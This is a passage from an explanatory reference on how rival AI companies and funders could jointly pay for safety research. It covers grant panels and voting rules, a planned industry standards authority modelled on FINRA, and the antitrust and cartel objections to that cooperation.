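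In a pool with several payers, the S-process gives each party almost sole control of its own contribution. A, B and C could each choose recommenders they trust, and C's 10 million dollars would never go to anything C's recommenders reject. Unlike parties acting alone, they would see what the others were funding and avoid duplicating it. But they would still tend to underfund research that several of them like but none likes best.

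### What a panel solves and what it hides

Delegating grant decisions to a panel removes several problems described in the earlier sections. Payers that have no vote on grants can't hold out for a side payment, and they have less reason to misreport what they want. The panel can also act as the arbiter that independent parties lack, for example by deciding whether a proposal is safety research or work to improve a member's chatbot. Delegation saves time on small grants, where bargaining could cost more than a bad decision. It also means rival companies don't have to show each other their research plans.

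In Corazzini and colleagues' experiment, the players valued the projects equally, so the intermediary only had to help them agree on one. When funders want different research, a panel needs one of the rules in this reference to combine conflicting opinions.

Suppose A, B and C appoint a panel of ten reviewers in proportion to their money, so that A appoints six, B three and C one. Each reviewer ranks the programmes as the party that appointed them does. If the panel votes by majority, A's reviewers put the whole 100 million dollars into interpretability. If each reviewer directs 10 million dollars to their favourite, the result is the default. Many panels instead score the proposals and fund the one with the highest average. With three points for a first place, two for a second and one for a third, the totals are:

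| Programme | A's six reviewers | B's three reviewers | C's reviewer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 18 | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| Evaluations | 12 | 6 | 1 | 19 |
| Oversight | 6 | 9 | 2 | 17 |
| Verification | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 |

Evaluations win by one point. The same ten people with the same opinions have now produced three different results, so a fund that publishes its reviewers' names but not their rule omits important information. The scores are also easy to manipulate. If two of A's reviewers dishonestly move verification up to second place, evaluations drop to 17 points and interpretability wins.

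Truly independent reviewers would judge proposals on their merits and have no reason to do this. Payers can still influence the outcome by choosing the reviewers. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has no formal tie to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. Yet most of the money in its 2021 round went to organisations that openly identified with the movement, by one recommender's count, and most of the recommenders thought in similar terms. The applicants may have deserved the money, but a different group of recommenders would probably have chosen differently.

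Outsiders could check how well a fund serves its payers by testing whether its distribution is decomposable. The fund would need to publish each payer's contribution, the size of each grant and the research areas each payer approves of. The donation election described earlier publishes its counting rule and the amounts it pays out, although most of its voters are not its donors. The AI Safety Fund names its projects, but its announcements don't give the contributions or the size of each grant, so outsiders can't run the test.

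Delegation also does not keep payers solvent, and many of them depend on the same industry. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn and other major funders have much of their wealth in AI, and asks how likely leading AI companies are to lose, say, 80 per cent of their value within two years. One commenter thought the chance was above 10 per cent. If that happened, companies and foundations might cut their contributions at the same time, and the remaining payers could not easily fill the gap. According to another comment, research money might matter less in that case, presumably because AI would be advancing more slowly.

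### A planned standards body paid for by rivals

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a joint organisation, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which would set safety standards for the companies that build the most advanced models. Its reported tasks do not include giving research grants, but it is relevant here because rivals would have to pay for it jointly and agree on its decisions.

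The idea came from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who in July 2026 proposed an American organisation to test powerful AI systems before their release. According to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*, he wrote that its funding would have to be substantial and "likely mostly come from industry". The reports on the companies' plan don't give a budget, a scale of dues or a voting rule.

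Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog* reports that the planned authority would write guidelines for reporting safety incidents, decide how companies should carry out their voluntary promises, set qualifications for auditors, and support outside organisations that test models. Its planners disagree about whether it should test models itself. The US government already has a testing centre, but some planners think the centre has too little money and staff.

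The companies first wanted the federal government to oversee the authority. According to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a draft White House order stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed new rules. The White House then told the three companies to find agreement within the industry before it got involved. The authority was still a plan in the latest detailed reports, from late September 2026. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* gave the hoped-for launch as the end of the year or early 2027.

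It is separate from the voluntary accord that six technology companies signed at the White House that month. Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026) quotes a White House statement that the signatories will have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They also promised to hire an external auditor by the end of December. The two plans could overlap if the authority decides which auditors are qualified.

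The planners modelled the authority on FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms on the industry's behalf. But FINRA can discipline brokers because federal law requires most firms that deal with the public to belong to it, and a government agency supervises it. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) notes that the new authority's enforcement powers are not yet settled. Unless a law required membership, a company that disliked a standard could leave.

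The choice of voting rule would therefore matter as much as it does in a research pool. Suppose the three founders have one vote each and adopt standards by majority. Two could require a test that their own models already pass but the third's fails. By Maggi and Morelli's reasoning, the third would comply only if it valued future cooperation more than an earlier release. Unanimity would keep all three participating, but each could block any test that its own model would fail.

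### The cartel charge and antitrust law

Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, calls the big companies' cooperation "a cartel by another name". He accuses them of using fear to write the rules for everyone else, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (Yildirim, 2026). Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that companies asking for both regulation and an exemption from competition law should make everyone "deeply suspicious".

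Standards can shut out competitors even if they improve safety. Suppose an audit costs 5 million dollars per model. That is 0.025 percent of revenue for a company with 20 billion dollars in revenue, but 10 percent for a start-up with 50 million. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, reports that David Sacks, a presidential adviser, made a similar objection to laws proposed by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Sacks argued that large companies can absorb the fixed costs but makers of small custom models can't. Safety advocates reply that small models can be dangerous too, particularly if people can download them and remove their safeguards.

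The authority could reduce the problem by applying its standards only to the most capable models. 李 reports that the authority doesn't expect to include Meta or many developers of open models in its first evaluations, though it may include them if their models become capable enough. Leaving them out spares them the cost, but it could also leave them without a say in standards they might later have to meet. The terms of membership are still undecided.

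How antitrust law applies depends on what the companies agree to do. A coordinated pause in developing AI carries the most risk, because some legal experts think it could count as restricting output under the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law. For this reason, Amodei wants the government to mediate or issue waivers. In July 2026 Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced a bill that would exempt some safety cooperation between AI companies from antitrust law.

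Chris Lehane of OpenAI doesn't expect to need a waiver. He points out that airlines may already share sensitive information for safety, and that the Obama administration said companies could share information to defend against cyberattacks. Some experts agree that existing law is permissive enough. These precedents support sharing information about dangers, but they are weaker evidence that competitors may agree on when to release their products.

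A research pool should face less antitrust risk than a standards body or a pause. The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984 requires American courts to weigh the effects of a joint research venture instead of condemning it automatically, and it limits the damages for ventures that notify the government. A fund that pays outside researchers and publishes their results also leaves its members free to sell what they like. The fund would invite more suspicion if its members agreed to stop competing in safety research or kept the results from smaller rivals.

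The companies can't yet be sure how the government would treat the broader cooperation they want. Ferguson has made his doubts clear, and Attorney General Todd Blanche said he wouldn't take a position on an exemption before consulting the rest of the administration.
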